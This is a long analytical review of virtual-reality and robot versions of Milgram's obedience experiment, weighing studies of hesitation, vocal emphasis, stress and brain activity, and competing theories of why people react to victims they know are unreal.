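Participants can be led to believe that a robot victim is alive. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes a Milgram-style experiment in which participants gave a supposedly lethal chemical to a large robotic fish. They thought the fish was alive, so they were deceived, as Milgram's Teachers were. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) instead used a robot as the authority who gives the orders. With 20 people in each group, they found very high obedience to both the robot and a professor.

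### Which features cause the reluctance

The table compares four of the victims.

| Victim | What the participant perceived | Response when a participant wavered | Full obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram's actor in the same room | Human face, voice and protests | Up to four prods to continue | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Virtual woman, Visible condition | Animated face, recorded voice and protests | Permission to stop, with a mild push to continue | 17 of 23 (74%) |
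| Virtual woman, Hidden condition | Text answers and no protests | Permission to stop, with a mild push to continue | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| Robot in Eindhoven | Robot face, synthetic voice and protests | Up to three urges to continue | 20 of 20 (100%) |

Among the three victims who protested, obedience was lowest with the man, higher with the virtual woman and highest with the robot. This order would be expected if people were more reluctant to hurt a more human-looking victim. But only Milgram's Teachers had reason to believe that the victim could suffer, and the pressure to continue differed between the experiments. A better test would use several artificial victims that differ only in how human they look.

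*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to this. Each of its 201 participants watched one of three videos of people mistreating a robot, which was spider-like, two-legged or humanoid. However, the mistreatment also differed between the videos. In the spider video, a person tore off the robot's legs one by one, so a strong reaction could be a response to that act rather than to the robot's appearance.

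*The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes Bartneck on a study in which people saw someone abuse either a human or a robot and judged the two cases alike. In his shock experiment, however, everyone went to the highest voltage. These results suggest that people may condemn the abuse of a robot when they watch it and still commit it when an experimenter asks. According to *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), brain-scanning studies found that people who watch someone abuse a robot show patterns of brain activity similar to those they show for a human victim, but the activity is significantly weaker.

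A victim does not seem to need a face, a voice or protests to make people reluctant to harm it. The Microbug had none of these, yet one student called it a "poor boy". Perhaps its movements and the three minutes students spent guiding it were enough, or perhaps the experimenter's talk of killing encouraged students to think of it as alive. A robot's apparent character also matters. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* cites studies in which people were less willing to turn off a robot that behaved agreeably or intelligently.

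Protests may also have an effect when they appear only as text. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 people in the United States played a three-round game with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. In each round, they could harm the model for a small bonus, and it would vividly simulate suffering, or they could spare it and be thanked. They generally doubted that AI systems can suffer, but on average they harmed the model in only 1.4 of the three rounds. Nobody had ordered them to harm it, though, and the thanks may have influenced them as much as the simulated suffering.

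None of these obedience experiments separates the effects of the victim's face, voice and protests. Researchers could fairly easily isolate the effect of protests. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* treats a robot's social skills and its objection as separate factors in people's decisions to turn it off, and researchers could do the same in experiments with shocks.

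The effect of the Learner's likeness to the participant is harder to isolate on video, because two actors of different ethnic origins also differ in their faces, voices and acting. An animated Learner avoids this problem because, as Parsons and colleagues point out, researchers can control a virtual character's movements independently of its body shape. Researchers could give every participant a Learner with the same words, voice and gestures, and change only the colour of her skin or replace it with metal.

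## Signs of concern in people who keep giving shocks

Most participants in the virtual experiments gave every shock, though many were plainly uncomfortable. Counting shocks doesn't distinguish people who obey without concern from those who obey while trying to spare the Learner. Two participants in 2006 admitted stressing the correct answer to help the virtual woman, and Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues designed a new experiment to measure this kind of help in all participants.

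Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues also tested Milgram's explanation of obedience. In *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram proposed that people under orders enter an "agentic state", in which they act as agents of someone else's will. The researchers take this to mean that obedient people concentrate so hard on their instructions that they lose sight of the harm they are doing. If that is right, people who obey should not try to help the victim.

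### Measuring help in decibels

The researchers recruited 40 male students at a London university, with an average age of about 21. They did not invite psychology students or postgraduates, to reduce the chance that participants would know Milgram's work. Each participant sat in a Cave opposite the Learner, a virtual male student in a university sweatshirt, who got 20 of 30 questions wrong. The Learner began to object at question 11, later shouted "You have no right to keep me here, let me out!", and fainted at question 28. A participant who hesitated heard Milgram's first prod, "Please continue." If he was still reluctant, the experimenter asked whether he wanted to quit.

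Before the session, the researchers randomly divided participants into two groups. The science group listed three good things about science, three things they had in common with scientists, and three policies that would help scientists. The student group did the same exercise about being a student. The exercise seemed to work, because on a questionnaire the science group identified more with science than the student group did, while the two groups identified equally with other students.

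For each question, the participant read out a cue word and four possible answers, with the correct one in capitals, such as "book" followed by "read", "write", "title" and "MARK". The researchers measured the loudness of each word and subtracted the average of the other four from the loudness of the correct answer. This removes differences in how loudly people generally speak. If a participant says "book" at 62 decibels, "read" at 60, "write" and "title" at 61 each, and "mark" at 66, the first four words average 61 and the score is 5 decibels. Decibels are logarithmic, so a gap of 6 means roughly twice the sound pressure.

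To allow for the effect of the capitals, the researchers had 20 other men read the same words in the same virtual room with no Learner and no shocks. These controls said the correct word 3.88 decibels louder than the other words. The difference was 3.27 decibels larger in the science group and 1.87 decibels larger in the student group. The controls, who had no Learner to help, therefore showed more than half as much emphasis as each group.

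The extra emphasis is also uncertain. For the science group, the 95% interval ran from 0.43 to 6.16 decibels, meaning that under the researchers' statistical model, the true difference has a 95% chance of lying in that range. For the student group, it ran from −1.00 to 4.74, so these participants may have given no extra emphasis, though under the model there is a 90% chance that they gave some. If the two groups were the same size, the average extra emphasis for all 40 participants was about 2.6 decibels, with an interval from just above zero to about 5.

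Because of how Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues set up their model, its "grand mean" is the control group's average. This number is almost certainly above zero, which shows only that people read capitals more loudly, though they also cite it as evidence of help.

### Other reasons to stress a word

The control group is the weakest part of the design. The researchers recruited it after the main experiment, so they did not randomly assign participants to have a Learner or not. The controls were also more than five years older on average, at 26, and probably included some postgraduates, whom the researchers had excluded from the main study. Older students may read a list of words aloud differently from younger ones, so a difference between the groups may not be a response to the Learner's pain.

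The controls also had nobody to talk to. People tend to speak more expressively to a listener than to an empty room, and someone testing a fellow student may emphasize the right answer because they want the student to do well. Either habit would raise the score even if the participant wasn't worried about electric shocks. A better control would be a Learner who sits in the same chair and makes the same mistakes but never receives a shock.

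The recordings might also have helped to show why participants stressed the correct word. If they were worried about the Learner, the emphasis should have grown after question 11, when he began to object. If they were just speaking to a listener, it should have been there from the start. But the analysis gives each participant a single score for the whole session, so it can't show when the emphasis appeared.

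In the popular article *Would You Give a Virtual Electric Shock to an Avatar?*, Gonzalez Franco and Slater make a stronger claim than the paper does. They write that participants were trying to cheat, "even if unconsciously", and call this clear evidence of a kind of disobedience. A difference of two or three decibels from an older group with no listener is not clear evidence of that. It is also hard to see how someone can disobey an instruction without knowing it.

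Recordings from Milgram's laboratory are another reason for caution. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, describes an analysis of 136 sessions by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy. They checked whether each Teacher completed all five steps that went with a shock, from reading the question to announcing the right answer. Obedient Teachers broke the procedure in 48.4% of these sequences, and those who eventually refused had broken it in 30.6%. The most common violation among obedient Teachers was reading the next question while the Learner was still screaming. The Learner could not have heard the question, so he was bound to get it wrong and receive another shock.

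Talking over the victim's screams is almost the opposite of helping him. It shows that people who continue don't always make things easier for the victim, even when they have good reason to think he is real. It doesn't prove that these Teachers were callous, because a man who talks over screams may be desperate to get the session over with, and we can't tell his reasons from the tapes.

### Longer hesitation, less stress

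Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues measured concern in two other ways. They looked at the time between the end of the Learner's answer and the shock, especially for the last two shocks, and at how much each participant's score rose on the 24-item questionnaire about bodily signs, which the 2006 study had also used. They did not know how identifying with science would affect concern. It might make people care less about the Learner because they wanted the study to succeed, or care more because good scientists look after their participants.

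| Measure | Science group | Student group |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the correct word, compared with the controls | +3.27 decibels | +1.87 decibels |
| Average increase in stress score | 15.8 | 28.7 |
| Withdrew before the last shock | 2 | 4 |

Participants in both groups slowed down towards the end. Allowing for each person's usual speed, the science group took about 1.7 seconds longer over the last two shocks than the student group (interval −0.33 to 3.65). As with the long waits in 2006, participants may have spent some of this time waiting for an answer, because the Learner had fainted before the session ended.

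The science group seemed to help the victim more and hesitate longer, yet reported less stress, but all of these differences are uncertain. Under the model, there is an 81% chance that the science group really emphasized the correct word more than the student group did. Reported stress differed by 12.9 points, with a standard error of about 10, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

Six people withdrew, four of them from the student group. If each group had 20 members and the exercise had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about two times in three. Gonzalez Franco and Slater nevertheless write that people who identified less with science were more likely to withdraw.

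Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues suggest that helping the Learner relieves stress, which would reconcile the stress result with the other two. A participant who has emphasised the right answer and still hears a wrong one can tell himself that he did his best and that the Learner is to blame. In the science group, participants who emphasised the correct word more reported less stress. The student group showed no such relationship. Under the model, the probability that the relationship differed between the groups is 92%.

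Concern may have lowered stress, but the researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and they call it tentative. They had planned to treat stress as a sign of concern, but the group that seemed more concerned turned out to be less stressed. Because concern could have been used to explain either high or low stress, the result gives their explanation little support. The link between emphasis and stress could also run the other way, since a relaxed person may read more expressively than a tense one.

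### Did the experiment refute the agentic state?

Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues conclude that their findings "constitute a refutation" of Milgram's explanation. In their view, people who give shocks have not stopped caring about the victim.

The idea that obedient people don't notice their victim was already in trouble. Milgram's own Teachers trembled and groaned. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, point out that his participants were most likely to stop when the Learner protested most strongly, which makes no sense if they were attending only to the experimenter. They also note that Teachers almost always refused after the fourth prod, the only one that was clearly an order. People in a state of blind obedience should have responded to it best. (It also came last, so it only reached people who had resisted the other three.)

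The 2018 experiment, then, adds some evidence to an already strong case against the idea that the Teacher is oblivious. But Milgram's explanation can also be read as a claim about responsibility, and Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) defend this version of it in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*. On their reading, Milgram thought that obedient people knew they were doing serious harm and suffered acute stress because of it, but did not feel fully responsible. A person in this state might well emphasize the right answer, because he could see that the Learner was in pain and try to help while still feeling that the decision to continue was the experimenter's.

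Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues did not measure how responsible their participants felt, so their results are hardly evidence for or against this version. Other evidence on responsibility is mixed. Grzyb and Dolinski cite data in which Milgram's fully obedient Teachers assigned only slightly more responsibility to the experimenter than to themselves, though people may judge themselves more harshly afterwards than they did while giving the shocks. According to The Psychologist, just under 60% of 46 obedient Teachers said in later interviews that they had been following instructions. That fits a loss of responsibility, but people also say this when they want an excuse.

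Experiments with real shocks provide more direct support for the responsibility version. *Obeying orders reduces vicarious brain activation towards victims' pain* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2020) compared people who caused another person pain under orders with people who chose freely whether to do so. Under orders, participants felt less responsible, and two brain regions that often respond to other people's pain were less active, according to PsyPost's *Brain imaging study reveals blunted empathic response to others' pain when following orders* (2021). People can evidently notice a victim and still feel less accountable for hurting him.

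Some of the 2018 researchers favour a rival theory, engaged followership, in which people obey when they identify with the experimenter's cause and believe they are doing something worthwhile. The researchers state in their paper that the findings do not count as support for this theory, since they had made no specific prediction about how identifying with science would affect concern. The popular article is less careful and says that the participants fit the profile of an engaged follower. Grzyb and Dolinski object that obedience was just as high in another experiment that presented the memory test as commercial market research, which is not a particularly noble cause.

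### Concern for the victim, or one's own distress

Participants may have hesitated and felt stressed because of the Learner without being concerned for him. Psychologists distinguish empathic concern, a feeling for another person that makes one want that person to be all right, from personal distress, which is discomfort at witnessing someone's suffering and makes one want the experience to end. Either may lead a person to sweat, hesitate and ask to leave.

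Cheetham, Pedroni and colleagues (2009), in *Virtual Milgram*, investigated which of the two a virtual victim produces by scanning participants' brains while showing them material adapted from the 2006 experiment. The 16 participants were all women studying at the University of Zurich, with an average age of about 23, and none knew of Milgram's experiment. The researchers clearly reminded them that they could withdraw at any time and that the Learner and her pain were not real.

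A scanner needs many repetitions of the same event, so the researchers replaced Milgram's steady escalation with 75 short trials, which each participant completed while wearing a display that showed a flat image. In 21 trials, the virtual woman answered correctly, and the participant pressed a button and watched her. In the other 54, she answered wrongly, and the participant pressed a different button to give her a shock of 75, 150 or 225 volts. The virtual woman then screamed, grimaced and moved her head and upper body for three seconds. A participant who failed to press the button received a stern message that she must punish every mistake.

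Fourteen of the 16 participants gave every shock, and the other two left out a few. The participants were slower to press the shock button than the button for correct answers, which could be a sign of reluctance. It could also be because the researchers had told them not to press until they were absolutely sure which button was due, and people may take longer to be sure of a mistake than of a correct answer. They were no slower when the shock was stronger, which counts slightly against reluctance.

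The main analysis compared brain activity during the three seconds of pain with activity after a correct answer. Seeing the Learner in pain produced more activity in several areas, including the right amygdala, which responds to fear, anger and threat. It did not produce more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex or the insula. Those two areas respond when people are in pain and when they see others in pain, and researchers often treat their activity as a sign that a person shares someone else's feelings.

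Cheetham and colleagues also gave participants questionnaires about their usual reactions to other people. Women who said they tended to become upset when others were in distress showed stronger responses to the Learner's pain in some of the brain areas studied, including the left amygdala. Women who scored high on fantasy, the tendency to imagine oneself into stories and fictional characters, also showed stronger responses in some areas, but not in the amygdala. Scores for empathic concern and for taking other people's perspective did not predict the response in any of the areas.

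The researchers favoured personal distress as the explanation because the brain areas they associated with shared feeling had not responded to the Learner's pain, and the women who responded most were those who were easily upset, not those who were especially compassionate. The interviews afterwards also support this explanation. Most participants thought the Learner looked angry, and an angry face and a scream could unsettle someone who had no sympathy for her.

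The evidence is still thin, and Cheetham and colleagues rightly call their findings exploratory. They measured correlations in only 16 people, which makes the estimates imprecise, and did not correct their threshold for the many points in the brain they tested, so some of the links with distress and fantasy may be false positives. The lack of a link with empathic concern is harder to dismiss, because none appeared even at a much looser threshold, which a correlation of about 0.43 would have passed.

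Another difficulty is that the comparison shows only where activity differed between the two kinds of trial. As Cheetham and colleagues note, if participants were tense for the whole 35 minutes, the cingulate and insula might have been active throughout, and the comparison would have missed this activity. Only the trials with pain contained a scream and a sudden movement, so some of the extra activity may be a response to noise and motion. The researchers could have checked this by having the Learner make sounds and movements unrelated to pain, such as cheering or sneezing.

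Knowing that the Learner was unreal could explain why participants' cingulate and insula did not respond, if they really did not. However, knowing that nobody feels anything does not always prevent this response. Cheetham and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people watched needles enter a hand they knew was numb, and their brains still responded as if to someone in pain. Orders may have mattered more. The Zurich participants had to give every shock, and Caspar and colleagues found that people who hurt someone under orders show less activity in these two areas. By contrast, *Psychopathic traits mediate guilt-related anterior midcingulate activity under authority pressure* reports greater activity in the insula and part of the cingulate when participants in a virtual obedience task carried out harmful actions. The lack of response in Zurich may therefore be specific to that experiment.

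Distress also does not rule out concern. Some psychologists think personal distress can begin as empathy that a person fails to control. On that view, the participants may have started to empathize with the Learner and then become absorbed in their own discomfort.

The emphasis participants put on the correct word in the 2018 study doesn't show whether they were concerned for the Learner or wanted to relieve their own distress, because a correct answer also spares them the next scream. An experiment could better separate these motives by giving participants a switch that hides and silences the Learner but does not stop the shocks. Someone who only wants relief could use the switch and keep giving shocks, whereas someone concerned for the Learner would have no reason to feel better about the next one.

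### When almost everyone obeys

A count of shocks is least informative when hardly anyone refuses, because two groups could feel very differently about what they are doing and still give nearly the same number. Emilie Caspar, who led the study with real shocks, reports in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* that only 27 of about 800 volunteers (3.3%) in her experiments disobeyed her.

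Counting how often the experimenter has to prod participants can reveal a difference between groups that is hard to see from who finishes. Grzyb and Dolinski ran a shortened version of Milgram's procedure that ended at 150 volts, with a human Learner behind a wall and 40 participants in each of two groups. In one group, participants taught the Learner the words before testing him, which should have made them feel partly responsible for his mistakes. Nine of them refused to finish, compared with four of those who only tested him, and this difference was not significant. But the experimenter had to prod the participants who had taught the Learner significantly more often.

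Milgram's recordings also show resistance that doesn't appear in the totals. *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light on Stanley Milgram's famous obedience experiment* (Dolan, 2016) describes a study of 117 sessions in which both the Teachers who refused and those who eventually obeyed had resisted the experimenter or tried to. The table of results groups Teachers who argued and then gave in with those who never objected, even though they went through much of the same experience as those who refused.

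Hesitation, help and argument show that people can give every shock without being indifferent to the victim, but these signs don't reliably predict whether a person will stop. In the 2018 experiment, participants slowed down towards the end and probably emphasised the right answers, yet 34 of the 40 still gave the last shock to a Learner who had fainted.

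## Why people react to a victim they know is unreal

Every participant in the Cave knows that the Learner cannot be hurt, yet some of them sweat, stall and ask to leave. Researchers and philosophers disagree about what these people are reacting to. It could be the illusion of a real scene, the Learner's social signals, a story they are imagining, or the experimenter in the next chair. If they are reacting mainly to the experimenter, their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would treat a real victim.

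### Place illusion and plausibility illusion

*Place illusion and plausibility can lead to realistic behaviour* (Slater, 2009) divides presence into two illusions. Place illusion is the feeling of being in the virtual place, and plausibility illusion is the feeling that the events there are really happening. In both cases the participant knows for certain that the feeling is false. Slater argues that people respond realistically when both illusions occur together.

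Place illusion depends on whether looking and moving work as they do in real life. People look around by turning their heads, leaning and crouching, and over a lifetime they learn how each movement changes the view. Slater and his co-authors returned to the theory in *A Separate Reality*, which argues that if a virtual-reality system reproduces these changes, the brain's simplest hypothesis is that the person is in the place they see. An ordinary monitor can't do this, because anyone who turns away from it sees the room they are sitting in. Boredom doesn't spoil the illusion, since people can be bored in a real room without doubting that they are there.

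Plausibility illusion is harder to produce, and *A Separate Reality* gives three conditions for it. The surroundings must respond to the participant's actions. Some events must be directed at the participant personally, such as a character's unprompted smile. And if the scene imitates real life, it must match what the participant knows about such situations. A small detail can violate this last condition. In a virtual bar built to study violence, some participants objected that football fans would never drink in a place with that decor. Yet nobody remarked on a whale that swam between tall buildings in a scene for people with a fear of heights.

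The 2006 Learner met the first two conditions fairly well. She looked at participants, asked them to speak up and reacted to each shock. The Hidden participants sat in the same Cave with the same head tracking, so they presumably had an equally strong sense of being in the virtual room, but none of them withdrew. A convincing place is evidently not enough to make people uneasy about giving shocks. This fits Slater's theory, which also requires plausibility, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the Hidden Learner never complained.

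People can also be reluctant to harm something even when they have no place illusion. In one experiment, people who were paid to harm the language model GPT-4o did so in fewer than half the rounds on average, though they were playing a text game, which doesn't put anyone in a virtual place. This is consistent with Slater's claim that the two illusions are enough to produce realistic responses, since he doesn't claim that they are necessary. But it raises the possibility that participants in the Cave would have reacted to the Learner's words without the immersive equipment.

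A more serious problem is that researchers sometimes infer the plausibility illusion from the reactions it is supposed to explain. *A Separate Reality* describes a pilot study in which 20 people attended a virtual version of a 1983 Dire Straits concert. About half of them noticed unpleasant behaviour in the crowd that the researchers had not programmed, and some women thought that men were ogling them. The paper takes their distress as proof of high plausibility, arguing that nobody would be disturbed by events that did not seem to be happening. But people are disturbed by events in novels, which do not seem to be happening either. *I Know It Is Not Real (And That Matters)* (2022) similarly argues that the plausibility illusion seems to overlap with its outcome. To use plausibility to explain why a participant hesitates, researchers need to measure it separately from the hesitation.

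Latoschik and Wienrich (2022), in *Congruence and Plausibility, Not Presence*, challenge the division into two illusions. In their model, plausibility results from evaluating how well a person's sensations, perceptions and knowledge fit together. *A Separate Reality* discusses a test of this model in which 40 people handled virtual cubes that either fell normally or floated. All but one found the falling cubes more plausible, but the floating cubes did not clearly reduce presence.

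Slater and his co-authors reply that the test measured how realistic people judged the cubes to be. They use "plausibility illusion" to mean something closer to an involuntary reaction, like jumping back when a virtual cube drops towards one's toes. Their definition fits the obedience experiments better, because nobody could have mistaken the 2006 Learner for a real woman, so a considered judgement of her realism would hardly explain why she upset people.

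### Explicit and implicit knowledge

Slater and colleagues had already suggested another explanation in 2006. Participants knew explicitly that they were hurting nobody, but everything they saw and heard, from the Learner's breathing to her cries after each shock, also gave them implicit knowledge that they were distressing something that resembled a human being. This implicit knowledge would explain why they waited for a silent Learner, which made no sense given what they explicitly knew.

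"Knowledge" is an odd word for the implicit part, because the Learner was not in distress and nobody can know something false. Presumably, participants registered the scene as a woman in pain and began to respond to it, regardless of what they believed.

Slater suggested in his 2009 blog post that people's bodily reactions, emotions and automatic thoughts are genuine, but that people can use their knowledge of the situation to control what they do. He had seen such reactions in an earlier study where people faced an audience of virtual characters. A negative audience made them anxious and a positive one gave them a kind of joy, though they all knew the audience wasn't real.

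If this is right, many participants should show stress but few should withdraw, which is roughly what happened in 2006.

However, most of Milgram's Teachers also showed stress and continued, and they were meant to believe the shocks were real. People can therefore be distressed and still comply without a conflict between two kinds of knowledge. Better evidence for such a conflict is that some virtual-reality participants said they kept going by reminding themselves that the Learner was unreal, but this depends on their being able to explain their own behaviour.

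### Automatic social responses to computers

In their 1996 book *The Media Equation*, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people treat computers and other media much as they treat real people and places. According to *Talking body*, they held that humans do not automatically distinguish real life from its representation in media, so they respond socially, without thinking, to a machine with human social characteristics. This idea led to research called "Computers Are Social Actors", in which people preferred computers that flattered them and thought better of a computer that the researchers had labelled a teammate. They also liked a computer more when it praised other computers than when it praised itself, according to *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*.

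None of these effects requires a Cave. On this theory, the 2006 participants responded to the Learner because she had a face and a voice, and they would have responded in much the same way to her on an ordinary screen. The theory explains small courtesies well, such as participants invariably speaking louder when the Learner asked them to.

But speaking louder is easy, and people may stop treating a machine as a person when it matters more. All 20 participants in Eindhoven gave a pleading robot the highest shock, although the experimenter's urging probably contributed. The theory also fits poorly with participants who had to keep telling themselves the Learner was unreal, because they were clearly thinking about the difference between a person and a program.

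The original findings may also be out of date. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* reports a direct replication that found no effect, and it attributes the change to the loss of novelty. Participants in the original study used computers every day, and many could program, but they mostly used them for e-mail and word processing and were not used to a computer that behaved socially. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts this result but predicts that the effect will hold for chatbots and language models, which are still emerging and give stronger social cues. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes another revision of the theory, in which people who deal with machines often enough learn separate habits for them and stop applying the ones they use with people.

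If novelty matters, it could have inflated the 2006 results. Few people in 2005 had met a life-sized virtual woman who looked at them and objected to what they were doing. Someone who has since spent years among virtual characters might find her easier to ignore.

### Feeling for people who do not exist

Philosophers have worked on a much older version of this problem, which concerns fiction. In 1975 Colin Radford asked how we can be moved by the fate of Anna Karenina. Pity seems to require a belief that someone is suffering. If a man tells you a harrowing story about his sister and then admits that he has no sister, you stop feeling sorry for her. Yet Tolstoy's readers pity Anna even though they know from the start that she does not exist. Radford concluded that their response is natural but incoherent.

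Radford's view implies that a participant who pities the virtual Learner is being inconsistent in a very ordinary way. This allows for the participant's reaction but doesn't predict how strong it will be, or whether the participant will act on it. The researchers seem to have expected some inconsistency. They ended each 2006 session by having the Learner reappear and say that she was fine, and participants who never thought she was hurt would seem not to need that reassurance.

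Kendall Walton argued in a 1978 article that people don't really have the emotions they seem to feel towards fictional things. He imagined Charles, who watches a horror film in which a green slime oozes towards the camera. Charles's heart pounds, but he doesn't run out of the cinema or call the police. Walton thought that Charles was playing a game of make-believe with the film as a prop, much as children pretend that globs of mud are pies. In the game Charles is afraid, but he actually has only "quasi-fear", which feels like fear without the belief that he is in danger.

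The obedience experiments fit this theory in some ways. A participant has more to do in the game than Charles does, because he plays the Teacher, and calling "Hello? Hello?" to a silent Learner could be part of the game. In the Zurich brain-scanning study, women who readily imagined themselves into stories showed stronger responses to the Learner's pain in some brain areas. Make-believe could also explain why people see things that nobody programmed, like the stares at the virtual concert, since players often add details to a game.

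Withdrawals are harder for Walton to explain. Charles stays in his seat, whereas six participants in the Visible condition stopped the session because of how it made them feel. If a feeling is strong enough to make someone leave, it is hard to see why it should be called a quasi-emotion rather than an emotion. One could reply that refusing was also part of the game, and that these participants chose to play a Teacher with a conscience, but they also ended the actual experiment.

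Tamar Gendler explained Charles's reaction differently in 2008. She thinks he believes that he is safe but also has an "alief", an automatic or habitual attitude that can conflict with belief. An alief combines an impression of the situation with a feeling and an impulse to act. In her account, which *I Know It Is Not Real (And That Matters)* quotes, Charles's alief is roughly that a dangerous creature is coming at him and that he must fight or run. Someone facing the Learner might have the alief that a woman is in pain, that this is horrible, and that it must stop.

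Alief explains much the same reactions as implicit knowledge, without implying that participants knew something false. It explains why a participant can be sure that the Learner is a program and still recoil when she screams. It is less helpful for explaining why many participants in the Visible condition hesitated for a long time when the Learner fell silent, because a habitual impulse should be quick. They may have felt immediate discomfort and then thought about what to do, in which case the delay reflects the thinking more than the alief.

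Beliefs seem to affect the body as well as deliberate choices. *I Know It Is Not Real (And That Matters)* describes an experiment in which everyone saw the same animated face. One group believed it was a picture on a screen, and the other believed it was a person looking through a window from the next room. The face's gaze caused less arousal in the group that thought it was a picture. Since both groups saw the same face, the difference must have come from what they believed.

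The paper also describes another study, in which participants had to step onto a virtual plank at a great height. Those who were more aware that the experience was virtual felt less fear and were more likely to jump off. This result is only a correlation, and calm people may simply find it easier to remember that the height isn't real.

*I Know It Is Not Real (And That Matters)* concludes that the feeling of presence and the awareness of unreality occur together, and that the awareness weakens the effects of the feeling. The paper compares this awareness to the glass between a zoo visitor and a poisonous spider. The visitor sees the same spider as they would without the glass, but it no longer means the same thing. Slater also says that this knowledge dampens people's responses, and the 2006 participants did react less intensely than Milgram's.

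If knowing the victim is unreal weakens every reaction, however, a mild response in the Cave could come from someone who would be very upset by a real victim or from someone who would be only slightly upset. To tell these people apart, the experimenter would need to know how much that knowledge had weakened each person's response.

Awareness can also turn fear into enjoyment, as on a roller coaster. Participants in the plank study enjoyed the fear more when they were more aware that the height was virtual. This does not seem to have happened with the virtual Learner, since all the Visible participants reported negative feelings. Perhaps knowing that one is safe removes what is bad about a frightening height, but not what is unpleasant about doing something that looks cruel.

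### Acting the part

Participants may be reacting to the experiment itself, whereas the explanations above all assume that they are reacting to the Learner. The psychiatrist Martin Orne argued in 1962 that volunteers use cues, which he called demand characteristics, to work out what a study is about, and then behave as good participants should. He also showed how much people will do simply because they are in an experiment. Looking for a task so pointless that volunteers would refuse it, he had them fill sheets of paper with additions and tear up each sheet when they finished, but they kept going for hours.

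In 1968 Orne and Charles Holland applied this criticism to Milgram's experiment. The experimenter sat calmly while a man appeared to be in agony, so any sensible Teacher should have realized that the man was in no real danger. Orne and Holland thought that many Teachers had suspected this and played along.

Participants in the virtual experiments had no suspicions about the victim to hide, because they already knew she was unreal. But they could still guess that the researchers were interested in whether she upset people. In the 2006 study, they met a professor, wore electrodes, heard that the session might be stressful, and then watched a virtual woman beg them to stop. A helpful participant might therefore act concerned, by waiting before giving a shock or by turning to the experimenter to ask what to do.

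The interview question about whether participants had ever wanted to stop could have had a similar effect, because asking people about a feeling can suggest it to them. *A Separate Reality* describes a study in which Slater asked people how "colourful" the previous day had been. He had invented the concept, and participants had probably never thought of their days that way, but their answers correlated with those they gave to other questions.

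Politeness, by contrast, may keep people going, because they have agreed to take part and want to keep their word. Orne's volunteers kept adding numbers and tearing up the sheets with no victim to worry about, so it is not surprising that most people in the Cave gave every shock. But while politeness explains why people would tolerate an unpleasant session, it doesn't explain why they found it unpleasant.

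Demand characteristics can explain either result, because a participant who stops could be showing the concern that the researchers hoped to see, and one who continues could be doing what the experimenter asked. The explanation is testable only if its supporters predict beforehand which cue participants will follow.

The usual reply to the claim that participants were pretending is that people can't easily sweat on purpose, though they can choose to hesitate. The skin-conductance and heart-rate results from 2006 are therefore good evidence that the Visible participants were not all calmly pretending.

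Participants' bodily responses are weaker evidence against wholehearted role-play. Actors can make themselves really upset, and Parsons and colleagues even say that imagined situations trigger the same emotional responses as physical ones. The experimenter's presence might also have made participants self-conscious, especially when the Learner was shouting at both the participant and the experimenter. Slater and colleagues concede that watching a distressing or violent film might produce the same kinds of bodily response.

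### The comparison with a film

A film can also raise people's arousal, so Slater and colleagues rely on behaviour to distinguish their experiment from one. People sometimes scream at a horror film or shout at players on television, but they don't expect to change what happens. In the Cave, participants' actions did affect what happened. Slater and colleagues argue that participants waited, repeated the question or withdrew because they wanted to avoid giving the shock and "the unpleasant consequences that would follow".

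*A Separate Reality* makes a similar argument by contrasting virtual reality with books. Someone who reads about a fire in a train station does not run away, but when researchers put people in a virtual station and made the other travellers suddenly start running, participants tended to follow them.

The argument shows that participants treated the Learner as someone who would respond to them, which was reasonable because she was an interactive program that cried out when they pressed the button. A video-game player who hesitates before attacking a friendly character also expects the game to react, but that doesn't mean the player has mistaken it for reality. A game is a closer comparison than a film because players, like people in virtual reality, can affect what happens.

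Participants also had a reason to delay that had nothing to do with the Learner's welfare. They could hear the screams, and most people would rather not hear screaming even when they know no one is in pain. The "unpleasant consequences" that Slater and colleagues mention could be consequences for the participant.

Repeating the question is stronger evidence than waiting, because someone who only wants to put off a scream can sit in silence, whereas rereading the question gives the Learner another chance to answer. The Hidden participants also controlled what happened next, but none of them repeated the question. Control over events was therefore not enough to produce the behaviour, which must have had something to do with seeing or hearing the Learner. Even so, as with the long waits, the participants who repeated the question may simply have been expecting an answer.

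### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test most of these explanations by keeping the Learner's words and screams the same and changing one other thing.

| Change to the experiment | What it tests | Result in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off head tracking, so that the view no longer follows the participant's movements | Place illusion | Less stress and hesitation |
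| Make the Learner's glances and movements unrelated to what the participant does | Plausibility illusion | Less stress and hesitation |
| Tell one group that people usually stay calm, and another that they usually become upset | Demand characteristics | The second group hesitates more |
| Show some participants a recording of another person's session | Slater's film argument | Less stress in those who only watch |

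The second change is practical, since *We Wait* describes a study of how a character's responsiveness affects presence in a virtual-reality news story.

According to *A Separate Reality*, Slater's theory also predicts that place illusion tends to return after a technical fault, because head movements soon change the view correctly again, but that plausibility illusion does not return, because people lose interest once they notice that a character is unaware of them. By the paper's own account, there is little evidence for this so far. An obedience experiment could test it by interrupting some sessions with a brief tracking fault and others by having the Learner answer a question that nobody has asked. If the theory is right, participants' stress should return after the tracking fault but not after the Learner's mistake.

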